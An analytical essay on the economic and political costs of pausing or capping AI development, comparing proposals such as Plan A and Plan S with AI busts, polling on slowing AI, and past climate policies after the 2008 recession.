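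Another reader argued that AI companies can justify their share prices only by replacing human labor on a huge scale, and that voters will not accept this quietly. This is probably the most important political objection. If the reader is right, workers will most want a pause when it would cost investors the most, so McCluskey's high-cost scenarios might be the ones in which a pause is easiest to keep.

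The timing of the losses could also be less orderly than in the model. McCluskey expected the debate over a pause to affect AI shares within a year, and he was already selling some of his own. If many investors did the same, part of the fall in share prices would come before any government had acted, and opponents could use that to argue against acting.

### Plan A: growth under a cap

*AI 2040: Plan A* tries to make restraint affordable by letting the economy grow quickly under it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for the scenario *AI 2027*, released the plan on July 9, 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and open their AI research to each other and the public. AI keeps improving until about 2035, when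 it matches top human experts at almost everything, and then nearly stops. McCluskey, who broadly supports the plan, describes its economic rules in McCluskey's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026):

- AI-run industry operates only in special economic zones, where other countries can monitor it.
- The number of robots and the amount of computing power may grow no more than fourfold a year.
- Companies need permits for both, and may trade them. In 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots, and a robot permit costs about $200,000.

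The government pays out most of the permit fees to American adults as a "citizen's dividend". Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports payments of $45,000 a person in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. In Alexander (2026), *Introducing Plan A*, the dividend starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035.

The figures for 2032 are roughly consistent. If the number of robots grows fourfold to 80 million, companies add 60 million that year, and permits for those would raise $12 trillion. Paying $45,000 to each of about 270 million adults would cost about the same. That is more than a third of today's US GDP, so the plan works only if AI makes the country far richer.

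Permits are valuable only because the cap makes robots and computing power scarce, so this dividend would give voters a reason to defend the limit. In the earlier example, companies want 100 units of computing power and a cap holds them to 60. A permit sells for 40, and the government collects 60 × 40 = 2,400. Raising the cap to 70 would lower the price to 30 and revenue to 2,100, and abolishing it would reduce revenue to zero. Public ownership of AI shares would instead give voters a reason to oppose the limit.

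An AI-led downturn would cut the dividend sharply. If demand fell from 100 units to 80, the permit price would drop to 20 and revenue would halve to 1,200. People would feel this as a realized loss, much as Alaskans did when their oil dividend shrank. Lifting the cap would reduce the dividend further, though a government might find that hard to explain.

The plan's growth figures are even higher than McCluskey's. The AI Futures Project expects 50% growth in 2032 despite the caps. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* notes that its model assumes away most of the obstacles that slow the spread of new technology. McCluskey reports growth of a little over 80% a year from 2033, though his own guess is 30% to 60%. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts that growth will reach 50% or that permit fees alone could pay for the dividend. If growth stayed near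 today's rate, companies might not want enough robots to reach the cap, and there would be no dividend. The cap would then cost very little, but the government would have broken a promise to every adult in the country.

In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project accepts that even if the plan worked, the slowdown and the sharing of research would dramatically cut AI companies' short-run profits compared with a race. It expects Nvidia to stay very profitable, which might divide the industry, but the leading labs would still have strong reason to oppose the deal as soon as it was proposed. In the scenario, a new president chooses a plan in 2029, so voters would wait about three years for their first payment, which could then arrive in 2032, a presidential election year.

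### Plan S: a near-total pause

The AI Futures Project also describes Plan S, a nearly complete pause with no fixed end. Under this plan, all major countries ban AI research, and progress becomes at least ten times slower. In a discussion of the project's *AI 2040*, one of the plan's writers called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

McCluskey thinks Plan S would probably be less stable politically because the economy would grow much more slowly. Without a boom to pay for a large dividend, a government could offer people little in return for what they gave up. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the AI Futures Project prefers Plan A partly for this reason. A simulation by RAND, a research organization, gives some idea of the difference in growth. In it, an economy that adopts AI agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one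 that limits AI to tools, assuming that somebody has solved the safety problems. If that gap stayed constant for twenty years, the economy with agents would end up roughly twice as large as the other.

But nearly all of that would be a forgone gain, which voters might overlook unless a rival left the agreement and grew faster. Shareholders would bear most of the immediate losses, as in McCluskey's pause.

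Alexander argues that any slow plan risks outlasting the agreement behind it. His examples are the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. These strongly support the claim that agreements between rivals break down, but they are only weak evidence that slow growth would end an agreement to limit AI. The last US-Russian treaty collapsed over tensions about Ukraine, and neither country left it because limiting warheads was slowing its economy.

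Fast growth could also make Plan A harder to enforce, as Tom Davidson explains in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. If one side breaks the deal, the other is supposed to destroy the violator's data centers, chip factories and robots, and would lose its own in return. By then these would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson doubts that governments would go through with it, and notes that Nvidia has already persuaded Washington to remove export controls on its chips. Plan S would leave governments with much less to destroy and the industry with less money for lobbying.

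Plan A would need constant bargaining too. McCluskey expects the robot cap to be the hardest part to negotiate, and fears that Democrats would demand a low cap to protect jobs while Republicans demanded a high one to create wealth. Each new permit total would give companies a chance to weaken the limit without attacking it openly. A ban would be simpler to defend, though officials would still have to decide what counts as AI research.

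Neither plan looks secure. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of the project, reports that the project's writers see a 48% chance that the Plan A agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Slower growth is a disadvantage of Plan S, but the claim that it would make the plan less stable overall is unproven.

### A bust that nobody ordered

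Forecast losses from an ordinary AI bust are much smaller. Capital Economics, a consultancy that expects slower growth but no recession, estimated in November 2026 that a pullback could take about 0.3 percentage points off US GDP growth, EconoTimes reports. The combined loss estimated above for a pause is four to seven times as large. One reason is that Capital Economics assumes firm demand and a gradual adjustment. It treats falling share prices, tighter financing and restrictions on data centers as separate risks that could increase the loss.

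In the IMF's latest downside scenario, from October, a decline in AI investment could reduce global GDP by 0.4% by 2028, according to The Express Tribune's *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026). This is a loss in the level of GDP, while the Capital Economics figure is a loss of growth, so the two are not directly comparable. Both are far too small to cause a recession by themselves. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, was more worried that investors could lose confidence and withdraw their money from AI, which could threaten the financial system.

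Georgieva also argued for limits on economic grounds: "If there are no safeguards, then the risks may exceed the opportunities." If she is right, mild rules such as testing requirements could support investment by making an accident less likely. The argument does not extend to a ban on large training runs, which would directly stop much of the investment.

A bust could also start outside the industry. The IMF said that AI spending had partly offset the economic harm from high energy prices caused by war in the Middle East. But economists at Moody's Analytics warned that a long war could "puncture" the boom by raising energy costs and interest rates. A downturn that began elsewhere might therefore become one led by AI. Pressure to protect AI could be intense for a few quarters and then lose much of its purpose.

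### Why a bust is a poor guide to a pause

Investment falls in a bust because people decide that AI is worth less than they thought, or because companies can no longer borrow, whereas a pause would cut investment while customers still want better models and investors still want to pay for them. A pause, like a cap, costs more when demand is strong, so forecasts of a bust probably understate the cost of a pause, even if investment fell by the same amount in both.

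Voters could blame the harm from a pause on the officials who voted for it, whereas they could blame a bust on reckless companies, banks, the Federal Reserve or the president. This difference may be smaller in practice, because retrospective voters care little about causes and because causes are easy to dispute, as with the fall in AI shares in November. Companies with disappointing profits would have an incentive to blame the restrictions.

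A government can lift a pause on AI in a day, but it cannot restore investors' confidence by decree after a bust. A pause is therefore less dangerous economically, since the government can end it if the damage is worse than expected. This also makes a pause harder to maintain, because everyone losing money from it knows to ask for it to be lifted. In a bust, companies may ask for the repeal of any existing limits, but repeal would not bring back missing customers, so subsidies or a rescue would help them more.

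Lifting a pause would not undo all of its effects, either. Companies would need time to rehire researchers and reorder chips. Investors would worry that the government might impose another pause, and their trust might take much longer to recover than share prices. If the pause was part of a treaty, leaving the treaty could restart a race with other countries.

A bust and a pause could also happen at the same time. Capital Economics expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and to fall in 2028, when the pause in McCluskey's model begins. If both happened, the pause would remove less investment than the model assumes, because companies would already be cutting back. Voters would see only one decline and would probably blame the government for all of it.

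## Surveys on costly protections in hard times

Nobody has yet polled voters during a recession in which their government was limiting AI. The closest comparison is probably environmental protection, which also requires people to give up some income now to prevent harm that may come later. Researchers still disagree about how the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009, which affected many countries, changed public support for environmental protection.

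### Unemployment and the environment

Support for environmental protection fell in the United States during the recession. Aton reports in *Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?* (2020) that Gallup found more Americans putting economic growth ahead of the environment than the reverse, for the first time in a quarter-century of polling. By 2010 nearly half of Americans thought that people were exaggerating global warming, 15 percentage points more than in 2007. That share did not return to its old level until 2016.

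The political scientists Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal argued in 2012 that economic insecurity was the main cause of declining belief in climate change. In decades of American polls and in European surveys, they found that belief fell as unemployment rose. Scruggs told Aton that the environment tends to be a "fair-weather friend". The usual explanation is that people can worry about only so many things at once, so fear for their jobs leaves less room for distant problems.

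Climate Strategies, a research network, describes a similar result from more than 155,000 respondents in 28 European countries between 2008 and 2017. Rising unemployment could sharply reduce concern about climate change, but mainly in the short term. In Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, the share of people who named the environment among the most important issues fell in the first years of the crisis but then recovered, reaching almost 9% in 2017, compared with just over 4% in 2008. In Greece, where the crisis was worst, the share was lower in 2017 than in 2008.

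Unemployment usually rises when growth slows, so it is hard to tell which of the two people react to. Kenny (2019), in *Economic conditions and support for the prioritisation of environmental protection*, tried to separate them with the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world the same questions. Respondents chose whether to prioritise protecting the environment, even if it caused slower growth and some loss of jobs, or growth and jobs, even if the environment suffered. Kenny compared answers from 21 countries before the recession (2004 to 2007) and in its aftermath (2010 to 2014).

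On average, the share choosing the environment fell by only about three points, from 57%. But it fell by 28 points in Spain and 16 in the United States, and rose by 13 in Germany and 21 in Hong Kong. Support did not rise in any country where unemployment rose. In Kenny's statistical model, 62% of people choose the environment when unemployment is 3.5% and 45% when it is 12.5%, a drop of roughly two points for each additional point of unemployment. After accounting for unemployment, Kenny found no detectable effect of GDP growth or GDP per person. The model covers only 20 countries, so the lack of a growth effect is less certain than the unemployment effect, which held up when Kenny removed any one country.

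If opinion about AI works the same way, support for a limit depends more on employment than on growth. AI investment adds a lot to growth but supports few permanent jobs. By a common rule of thumb, a year in which growth is one point below normal adds about half a point to unemployment. A pause that reduced growth by 2.2 points, the high end of the estimate based on Peter McCluskey's model, would then add about one point to unemployment and reduce support by about two points. A ban on building data centers might reduce support more for the same loss of growth, because it would immediately put construction workers out of work.

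Kenny's model accounts for only part of the American decline. Unemployment averaged 4.6% in 2006 and 8.9% in 2011, the years of the two American surveys. Under the model, a rise of that size would reduce support for the environment by about nine points, but support fell by 16.

### Cues from politicians

Politics is one possible explanation for the rest. Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz argued in 2017 that politicians had done far more than the economy to change Americans' minds about climate. They used a panel survey to compare the views of the same 1,043 Americans in October 2008 and in 2011. According to Aton, neither state and local unemployment, nor falling house prices, nor people's own reports of hardship significantly changed those views.

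People's climate beliefs apparently followed their member of Congress rather than the economy. *Public opinion on climate change driven by political cues rather than economics*, from NCEL, an association of environmentally minded state legislators, describes a strong correlation between changes in people's climate beliefs and changes in their representative's voting record on the environment. In 2008 the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, campaigned on his own climate policies. Within a year or so, leading Republicans were dismissing global warming as a hoax.

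The causation behind this correlation could run in the other direction, since voters who had already turned against climate policy may have elected different representatives in 2010. The first interviews took place a few weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, so the panel has no measurement from before the crisis.

Political cues and unemployment can both affect public concern. Breakthrough Institute's *Partisans, the Weather, or the Economy?* summarizes a study by the sociologist Robert Brulle and colleagues, which found that statements by Democrats in Congress raised concern the most and Republican votes reduced it the most. Kenny cites the same study as evidence that unemployment reduced concern. A recession also changes what politicians talk about. When Congress debated a carbon cap in 2009, opponents focused on energy prices, an argument that probably worked better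 because so many families were short of money. Some of the effect of political cues may therefore be an indirect effect of the recession.

Another American panel contradicts Mildenberger and Leiserowitz more directly. In *Do economic conditions affect climate change beliefs and support for climate action?*, Meyer (2022) found that each extra percentage point of local unemployment made people who were working or looking for work three to five points less likely to believe that climate change is real and requires action. National unemployment rose by nearly four points between 2008 and 2010, and about two-thirds of adults were in the labor force. If local and national unemployment have the same effect, Meyer's estimate implies a fall of 7 to 12 points among all adults. In one series of polls that NCEL cites, belief fell by 14 points, from 71% to 57%.

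### Why repeated polls and panels disagree

Kenny got apparently contradictory results from two kinds of survey. Kenny's *Environmental protection preferences under strain* uses a panel of 623 New Zealanders who placed themselves on a seven-point scale between safeguarding incomes and protecting the environment in 2002, 2005 and 2008. In 2005, after years of strong growth, 49% leaned toward the environment. In late 2008, with the country in recession, 45% leaned toward incomes, two and a half times as many as in 2005.

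Kenny concluded that personal feelings of insecurity could not explain the decline. People whose view of the economy had worsened since 2005 were not significantly more likely than others to turn away from the environment, and changes in household finances made virtually no difference.

Both findings can be right. Suppose a recession fills the news with layoffs and lowers support for a policy from 60% to 50% everywhere. National polls taken before and after will show the drop. A panel comparing a town that lost its factory with one that lost no jobs will find no effect of local hardship, because support fell by 10 points in both.

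New Zealand was close to this extreme. Almost 90% of the panel thought the economy had got worse over the past year and only 3% thought it had improved, so Kenny had few people to compare them with. Kenny accepts that the recession could have reduced support in other ways, for example by crowding the environment out of public debate.

Repeated polls have the opposite weakness. They pick up the whole change in opinion, but they cannot separate the effect of the recession from that of anything else that happened at the same time, such as Republicans changing their minds on climate. Comparing many countries helps, since American party politics cannot explain what happened in Spain. A panel, which questions the same people each time, rules out the possibility that the second poll reached a different sort of person. It also removes the influence of traits that stay the same, such as people's upbringing.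 But panels are often small and lose members. Little more than a third of the New Zealand panel answered all three times.

Repeated polls are the better guide to how much political trouble a government should expect from a limit, because that depends on the total fall in support, regardless of whose hardship caused it. Panel surveys are more useful for deciding how to respond. Generous unemployment benefits might protect the limit if personal hardship drives the fall, but an agreement between the parties would protect it better if people are following politicians.

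### Britain in 2020

The pandemic was a sharper test because the economy collapsed within weeks, for reasons unrelated to environmental policy. Beiser-McGrath (2022), in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern*, used a large British panel from November 2019 and June 2020. On a scale from 0 (full priority for the economy) to 10 (full priority for the environment), the average response moved 0.28 points toward the economy. The share of people naming climate or the environment as the most important issue fell by about one percentage point. These changes were small, but the panel had tens of thousands of responses, enough to detect them.

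The shift toward prioritizing the economy was clearest among people who had kept their jobs. People who had been unemployed both before and during the pandemic shifted toward the environment instead. Beiser-McGrath compares this to loss aversion, the tendency to care more about losing something than about gaining something of equal value, since people who had kept their jobs still had them to lose. This could also explain why unemployed Americans were no less likely than employed ones to support action on climate change during the Great Recession, a finding that Resources for the Future discusses. In Kenny's international data, however, the unemployed were less willing to put the environment first.

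People can also stay worried about a problem while wanting the government to deal with something else first. A separate panel of 1,858 British residents showed little decline in concern about climate change between April 2019 and June 2020. The economist Matthew Kahn, whose research found that recessions reduce interest in climate change, told Aton that recessions distract people from long-term issues but don't turn them into climate deniers. In a recession, polls might therefore still show high concern about AI even as fewer people want to pay for a limit.

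### What voters say about slowing AI

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was moving too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Results from other 2026 polls vary. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) gave a figure of 71% in May, while Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reported in September that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast.

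People can think AI is moving too fast without supporting a ban. The closest survey question to one about a ban appears in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), which found that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

Most pollsters who mention a downside to slower AI development mention losing ground to China. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, describes a Fox News poll that asked voters to choose between a careful approach to manage risks and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Far more voters chose the careful approach, but few people would object to care, and the question did not state that care might let China win. The polling company Change Research stated that risk explicitly in April 2026. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind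 China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, though their support was weaker. Still, a majority in the company's 2025 survey wanted to keep the US lead.

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked people whether they preferred limits on AI or policies to develop it as quickly as possible, then raised the threat of Chinese dominance and asked again. Support for rapid development rose by 14 points. The poll is from 2024 or earlier, and people who answer the same question twice may guess what the pollster wants to hear, but a change of that size could decide a close vote.

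The stated trade-off makes a large difference to the result:

| Poll | What people had to weigh | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ortutay and Sanders | Nothing | 64% say AI is developing too fast |
| Balara | Careful development or staying ahead of China | About 80% choose care |
| Swartz | Stricter rules or a more secure lead over China | A majority choose stricter rules |
| America's New Majority Project | Limits or speed, after a reminder about China | 50% choose limits, 33% speed |
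| RealClearPolling | A data center that adds $50 a month to energy prices | 12% support the data center |

### A price in money

None of these questions asks voters to accept slower growth or fewer jobs in return for a limit on AI, and those are the losses a recession would bring to mind. Climate researchers have tested how a cost of this kind affects support. Gazmararian, Mildenberger and Tingley (2023) describe large experiments by Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Each participant saw a global climate agreement with a randomly chosen monthly cost to households. Support fell by 20 percentage points when the cost rose from 1% to 2% of GDP.

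This effect is far larger than the effect of economic conditions. Kenny estimates that a loss of 1% of GDP that raised unemployment by half a point would reduce support for the environment by about one point. The comparison is rough because the two questions differ, but it suggests that a policy loses much more support when voters hear what it will cost them than when the economy gets slightly worse. If attitudes to AI were equally sensitive, a limit that had 60% support when it cost 1% of GDP would have 40% if it cost 2%.

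Voters may be less sensitive to the cost of limiting AI than to the cost of a climate agreement. Households would pay for a climate agreement through their energy bills, whereas much of the cost of a cap on AI training would be forgone gains, which people tend to overlook. To see a cap as costly, voters would also have to believe that AI helps the economy. In a February 2026 survey by YouGov (2026), more Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the economy than a positive one, and a majority thought companies were investing too much in it. David Sacks is betting that voters will accept AI because they like growth, but many of them do not associate AI with growth.

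At present, concern about the cost of living adds to opposition to AI. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that 29% of people named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 24% named blackouts, compared with 21% who named job losses. These answers favor limits on data centers more than limits on training, because people can connect data centers to their bills. The 12% support for a data center that raises energy prices by $50 a month also shows how unpopular almost anything becomes when it adds to monthly expenses. A poll on an AI limit that cost households $50 a month might find equally lopsided opposition.

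Surveys show less clearly how AI ranks against everyday concerns when people vote. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Most also called economic growth highly important, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. But respondents could call every item important. Figures are much lower when people are asked to name the most important issues, as in the Eurobarometer results for the environment. A politician who drops an AI limit may therefore lose fewer votes than the eight-in-ten figure suggests.

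Opinion could also change quickly if the parties divided over AI as they did over climate. So far, few people in AP-NORC's poll thought either party had an advantage on AI, and 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling it. An NBC News poll in early 2026 also found that voters trusted neither party with AI, and that 57% thought its drawbacks outweighed its benefits while 34% thought the opposite (The Washington Times, 2026). But agreement among voters does little to prevent such a split. McCain's support for climate policy did not stop his party from turning against it a year later, and Trump already opposes slowing AI down.

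### When people blame AI for lost jobs

In Kenny's survey question, environmental protection leads to job losses. Some politicians have promised jobs from clean energy, but few people expected a rule on carbon emissions to bring back the construction and factory jobs lost in 2008. Many people, however, see AI as a threat to their jobs and might support limits on it to protect those jobs. Rising unemployment could then increase support for limits instead of reducing it.

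The loss aversion that Beiser-McGrath found in Britain would also affect support for limiting AI differently. In 2020, people with jobs became more protective of the economy at the environment's expense. An accountant who fears that AI will replace her has the same reason to protect what she has, but she may want to slow AI down. A data-center electrician who fears unemployment would want construction to continue.

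This kind of fear is already common. Most Americans in the YouGov survey expected AI to reduce the number of jobs available. A March 2026 Ipsos poll, summarized in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), found that almost 75% wanted the government to act to prevent job losses from AI and 66% agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Public Citizen campaigns for AI regulation and chose which polls to include, but other pollsters have found similar levels of worry. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could imagine self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night.

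These polls do not show that fear for jobs causes support for limits. Distrust of technology companies may lead people both to expect job losses and to want AI slowed. A panel survey could test this by following workers before and after AI affects their occupation. Preventing job losses can also mean retraining workers, subsidizing employers or raising taxes on AI companies, none of which requires limiting AI training.

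Some of the damage to employment may already have happened. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers list AI as a possible cause, along with higher interest rates and technology companies' unusually heavy hiring in 2021 and 2022, which made some later decline likely.

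There are about 13 times as many missing jobs as the 112,713 announced job cuts that employers have attributed to AI. But the missing jobs come from reduced hiring, not layoffs, so most of the people affected have missed a gain rather than lost a job they held. Someone who is laid off may know whom to blame, but a graduate whose applications go unanswered cannot tell whether AI, interest rates or stronger candidates are responsible. If AI mainly reduces hiring, public anger may grow more slowly than the number of missing jobs.

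A recession could speed this up by turning a shortage of openings into layoffs. In a downturn that started outside the AI industry, companies might cut staff because sales were falling and still give AI as the reason. Workers would see AI companies growing while their employers shrank, which could increase support for limits just when economic growth depended most on AI. In an AI-led downturn, many people would lose their jobs because companies were spending less on AI. A limit would not help them, but they might still blame the industry for building too much.

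A cap on training would do little for workers whom companies can replace with existing models. It would mainly protect people whose work only better models could do, many of whom do not yet know they are at risk. A customer-service agent who lost her job to a chatbot would gain more from a rule on how companies use AI. People who support restraint because of job losses may therefore favor limits on inference, which would take away more of the benefits people already have than a cap on training would.

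## What happened to climate policy after 2008

Public support for environmental protection fell during the Great Recession, but governments can ignore polls, so the fall does not show that they dropped any rules. Many countries had limits on carbon emissions, or were close to adopting them, when the crisis began. Their experience is probably the best test of whether a recession makes governments retreat from such limits.

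A legislature can retreat from a limit by failing to adopt it, repealing it or delaying it. A government can also enforce a limit weakly, or leave it unchanged while demand falls so far that the limit has no effect. The five cases below include most of these outcomes and come from economies in very different conditions.

| Case | Economy | Reason given | Who pushed | What changed | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
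| US cap-and-trade bill, 2009–10 | Unemployment near 9.5% | Lost jobs, higher energy costs | Republicans, conservative activists, senators from fossil-fuel states | Failure to adopt | No national cap since |
| Spanish renewable payments, 2012–13 | Unemployment of 23% in 2012 | Debt of the power system | National government | Lower payments to existing plants | Support for new plants resumed in 2016 |
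| EU carbon market, from 2008 | Recession, then a debt crisis | None | Nobody | Cap kept, but permit price collapsed | Yes, over about ten years |
| British Climate Change Act, from 2008 | Recession, then austerity | Costs to industry | Treasury, some Conservatives | Law kept, later targets neglected | Target tightened in 2019 |
| Australian carbon price, 2014 | Growing, no recession | Jobs and power bills | New conservative government | Repeal | No general carbon price since |

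### The American bill

The Waxman-Markey bill would have capped US emissions and let companies trade permits. It passed the House by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. According to Grist's *Lessons from Senate climate fail* (2010), opponents mobilized over the summer while the bill's supporters were still celebrating. In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the political scientist Theda Skocpol describes how protesters then confronted Democrats at local meetings, advertisers targeted wavering senators, and one Senate compromise after another fell apart. The Senate majority leader, Harry Reid, gave up the effort in July 2010.

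Eric Pooley, a journalist who wrote a book about the fight over climate policy, told PBS in 2010 that the crash and recession had made it much harder to pass anything that imposed short-term costs. Some data support him. In Legal Planet's *Theda Skocpol on Federal Carbon Policy Design* (2013), Matthew Kahn reports that Google searches for "global warming" fell in states where unemployment was rising, and that conservative representatives from poor, high-carbon districts did not vote for carbon limits.

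But unemployment was about 9.5% both when the House passed the bill and when the Senate abandoned it, so a bad economy alone cannot explain why only the House acted. One difference was that the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. *Learning from past climate policy failures* notes that the Democrats lost their sixtieth vote when Senator Ted Kennedy died and a Republican, Scott Brown, won his seat. Democrats from states with fossil fuels reliably opposed carbon limits, so the coalition behind the bill had also counted on businesses to bring in Republican votes (Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap-and-trade legislation to fight global warming* (2013)), but those votes never came.

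Others thought President Obama had used up his political capital on health care and financial reform, according to Columbia University's *The Policy Buffet, Part 4* (2010). Congress passed both laws in 2010, so high unemployment did not stop it from regulating large industries.

Weaver's *Controversial Study Probes Reasons for* (2013) reports that Skocpol blamed the cap-and-trade bill's defeat on supporters who ignored growing polarization, and dismissed both the recession and Obama's leadership as excuses. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight* replied that the bill would have passed without the filibuster, or if the recession had come at another time. Nobody can test that claim, but a recession that took away only a few votes could have decided the outcome without being the largest cause.

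After the failure, the Obama administration could still regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act of 1963 because of a 2007 Supreme Court ruling. In 2015, when Republicans controlled Congress, the administration issued a plan for power plants, but the Supreme Court suspended it before it took effect.

### Spain's broken promise

Spain had promised owners of wind and solar plants fixed payments for their power, but it kept electricity prices too low to cover these payments and the system's other costs. By early 2012 the power system had a debt of €24 billion. PV Tech's *Spain backtracks on solar subsidies as €24 billion debt looms* reports that unemployment was 23% and that the government had to cut its budget deficit from 8% of GDP to 4.4% within a year. The government first stopped payments for new plants. One analyst welcomed this because he thought it removed the risk of cuts to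 payments for existing plants.

He was wrong, because in July 2013 a decree replaced the payment rules for existing plants as well. Its stated aim was to reduce the gap between the power system's costs and its income (Jones Day's *Spanish Government Modifies the Remuneration of Existing Renewable Energy Plants* (2013)). The gap that year was about €4.5 billion. Energia.gr's *Spain to slash costs in electricity sector reform* reports that consumers and the state budget were to contribute €900 million each. The remaining €2.7 billion, or 60%, was to come mainly from cuts to payments within the power system, including those to renewable plants. Spain's Constitutional Court upheld the decree, partly because it found that producers should have foreseen that the law might change (PV Tech's *Spanish court feed-in tariff ruling branded ‘superficial and alien to reality’*).

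Economic pressure caused Spain's retreat more clearly than any of the others. But Spain saved money immediately by cutting a subsidy, while dropping an emissions limit usually saves the treasury nothing. The decree's closest equivalents for AI would be cuts to an inspection agency or to payments for displaced workers.

Spain's experience also suggests that people with large, visible losses don't always get their way. The renewable industry said it supported 110,000 jobs, and its investors had built plants relying on a government promise. The government still cut their payments rather than let everyone's electricity bills rise steeply.

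### A cap that stopped biting

The European Union (EU) caps emissions from power plants and heavy industry and issues permits up to that amount. When the crisis cut industrial output, companies needed fewer permits, which made the cap cheaper to meet. Companies could save the permits they did not use, so the recession also weakened the cap for years afterward. If unused permits had expired, the cap would have been as strict after the recession as before it.

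Suppose the EU issues 100 permits a year and a recession reduces emissions to 90. After five years, companies have 50 spare permits, so they can legally emit 110 a year for the next five years. If they do, total emissions over the ten years are the same as if the recession had never happened.

By the time the EU acted, a permit cost about €4, compared with the €30 the EU had expected when it adopted its climate package, according to the S&D Group, the center-left group in the European Parliament. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, attributed the surplus of permits mainly to the economic crisis (EUbusiness' *Options to reform the European carbon market* (2012)). The S&D Group also blamed governments for issuing too many. Governments had issued too many before the recession as well. The price fell to zero in 2007, at the end of the market's pilot phase, because there were more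 permits than emissions and companies could not carry the extra ones into the next phase (Kruse, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' *Measuring environmental policy stringency in OECD countries* (2022)).

Repairing the market took about as long as the crisis and the recovery together. In November 2012 the Commission proposed delaying the sale of 900 million permits. The European Parliament narrowly rejected the plan in April 2013 but accepted a revised version that July. Since 2019 a Market Stability Reserve has withdrawn permits when too many are in circulation and released them when they are scarce. *Review of the EU ETS Market Stability Reserve* found that the surplus fell by 29% between 2013 and 2019, and that the reserve helped the market withstand the pandemic. Permits mostly cost less than €10 between 2012 and 2017 but €20 to €30 between 2018 and 2020. By the end of 2024 the EU had canceled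 3.2 billion permits under the system (The Brussels Times, *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits*).

Higher permit prices brought new political pressure. In March 2026, with war in the Middle East disrupting energy markets, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen wrote that the reserve should help "keep prices in check in the short term", S&P Global reports. In April the Commission proposed to stop canceling surplus permits. Its July proposal would also raise the cap, which could weaken the carbon price, according to Öko-Institut's *Out of balance*. Carbon Market Watch's *Shooting blanks* (2026) warns that without cancellation, old permits could undermine the market again. In August Sandbag's *EU ETS review impacts on the market balance* (2026) put the surplus, including permits held in reserves, at 1.7 times the emissions the market covered in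 2025.

The cap may therefore have survived the recession partly because the recession made it cheap to comply with. Companies had little reason to fight a limit that cost them €4 a ton, and leaders moved to loosen it when it became expensive.

### Britain and Australia

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 established a legally binding long-term emissions target, a series of limits called carbon budgets, and an independent committee to advise the government and monitor its progress. Both main parties supported it. David Miliband, the environment secretary, was able to persuade a skeptical Treasury to accept binding targets only because the Conservative leader, David Cameron, was so enthusiastic (Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does and does not mean*). The law passed in November 2008, about two months after Lehman Brothers failed.

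Cameron's government cut public spending heavily from 2010 but kept the Climate Change Act. His finance minister, George Osborne, said in 2011 that Britain should not cut emissions faster than the rest of Europe. The government reviewed the fourth carbon budget, which covers 2023 to 2027, and left it unchanged in 2014. CCCEP's *10 years of UK Climate Change Act* (2018) concluded that the political consensus had held, and that low-carbon sources had grown from 20% of electricity to 45% by 2016.

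Governments found it easier to keep the Act than to carry it out. *Mind the gap* (2016), a report by the campaigning lawyers at ClientEarth, called the Act "dangerously neglected" because for five years governments had not adopted enough policies to meet the fourth carbon budget. As Lockwood (2013) argued in *The political sustainability of climate policy*, writing a commitment into law does not guarantee continued political support. The recession also made the first carbon budget easier to meet by reducing output, so the early years were a weaker test of the Act than they might seem.

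The serious threat to the Act came much later. Lockwood writes in *The political sustainability of climate policy revisited* (University of Sussex, 2025) that the consensus began to erode under Rishi Sunak, who became prime minister in 2022. In October 2025, when Britain was not in recession, the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act. Parliament has continued to use the law since then, and seven carbon budgets now run to 2042, according to the Climate Change Committee.

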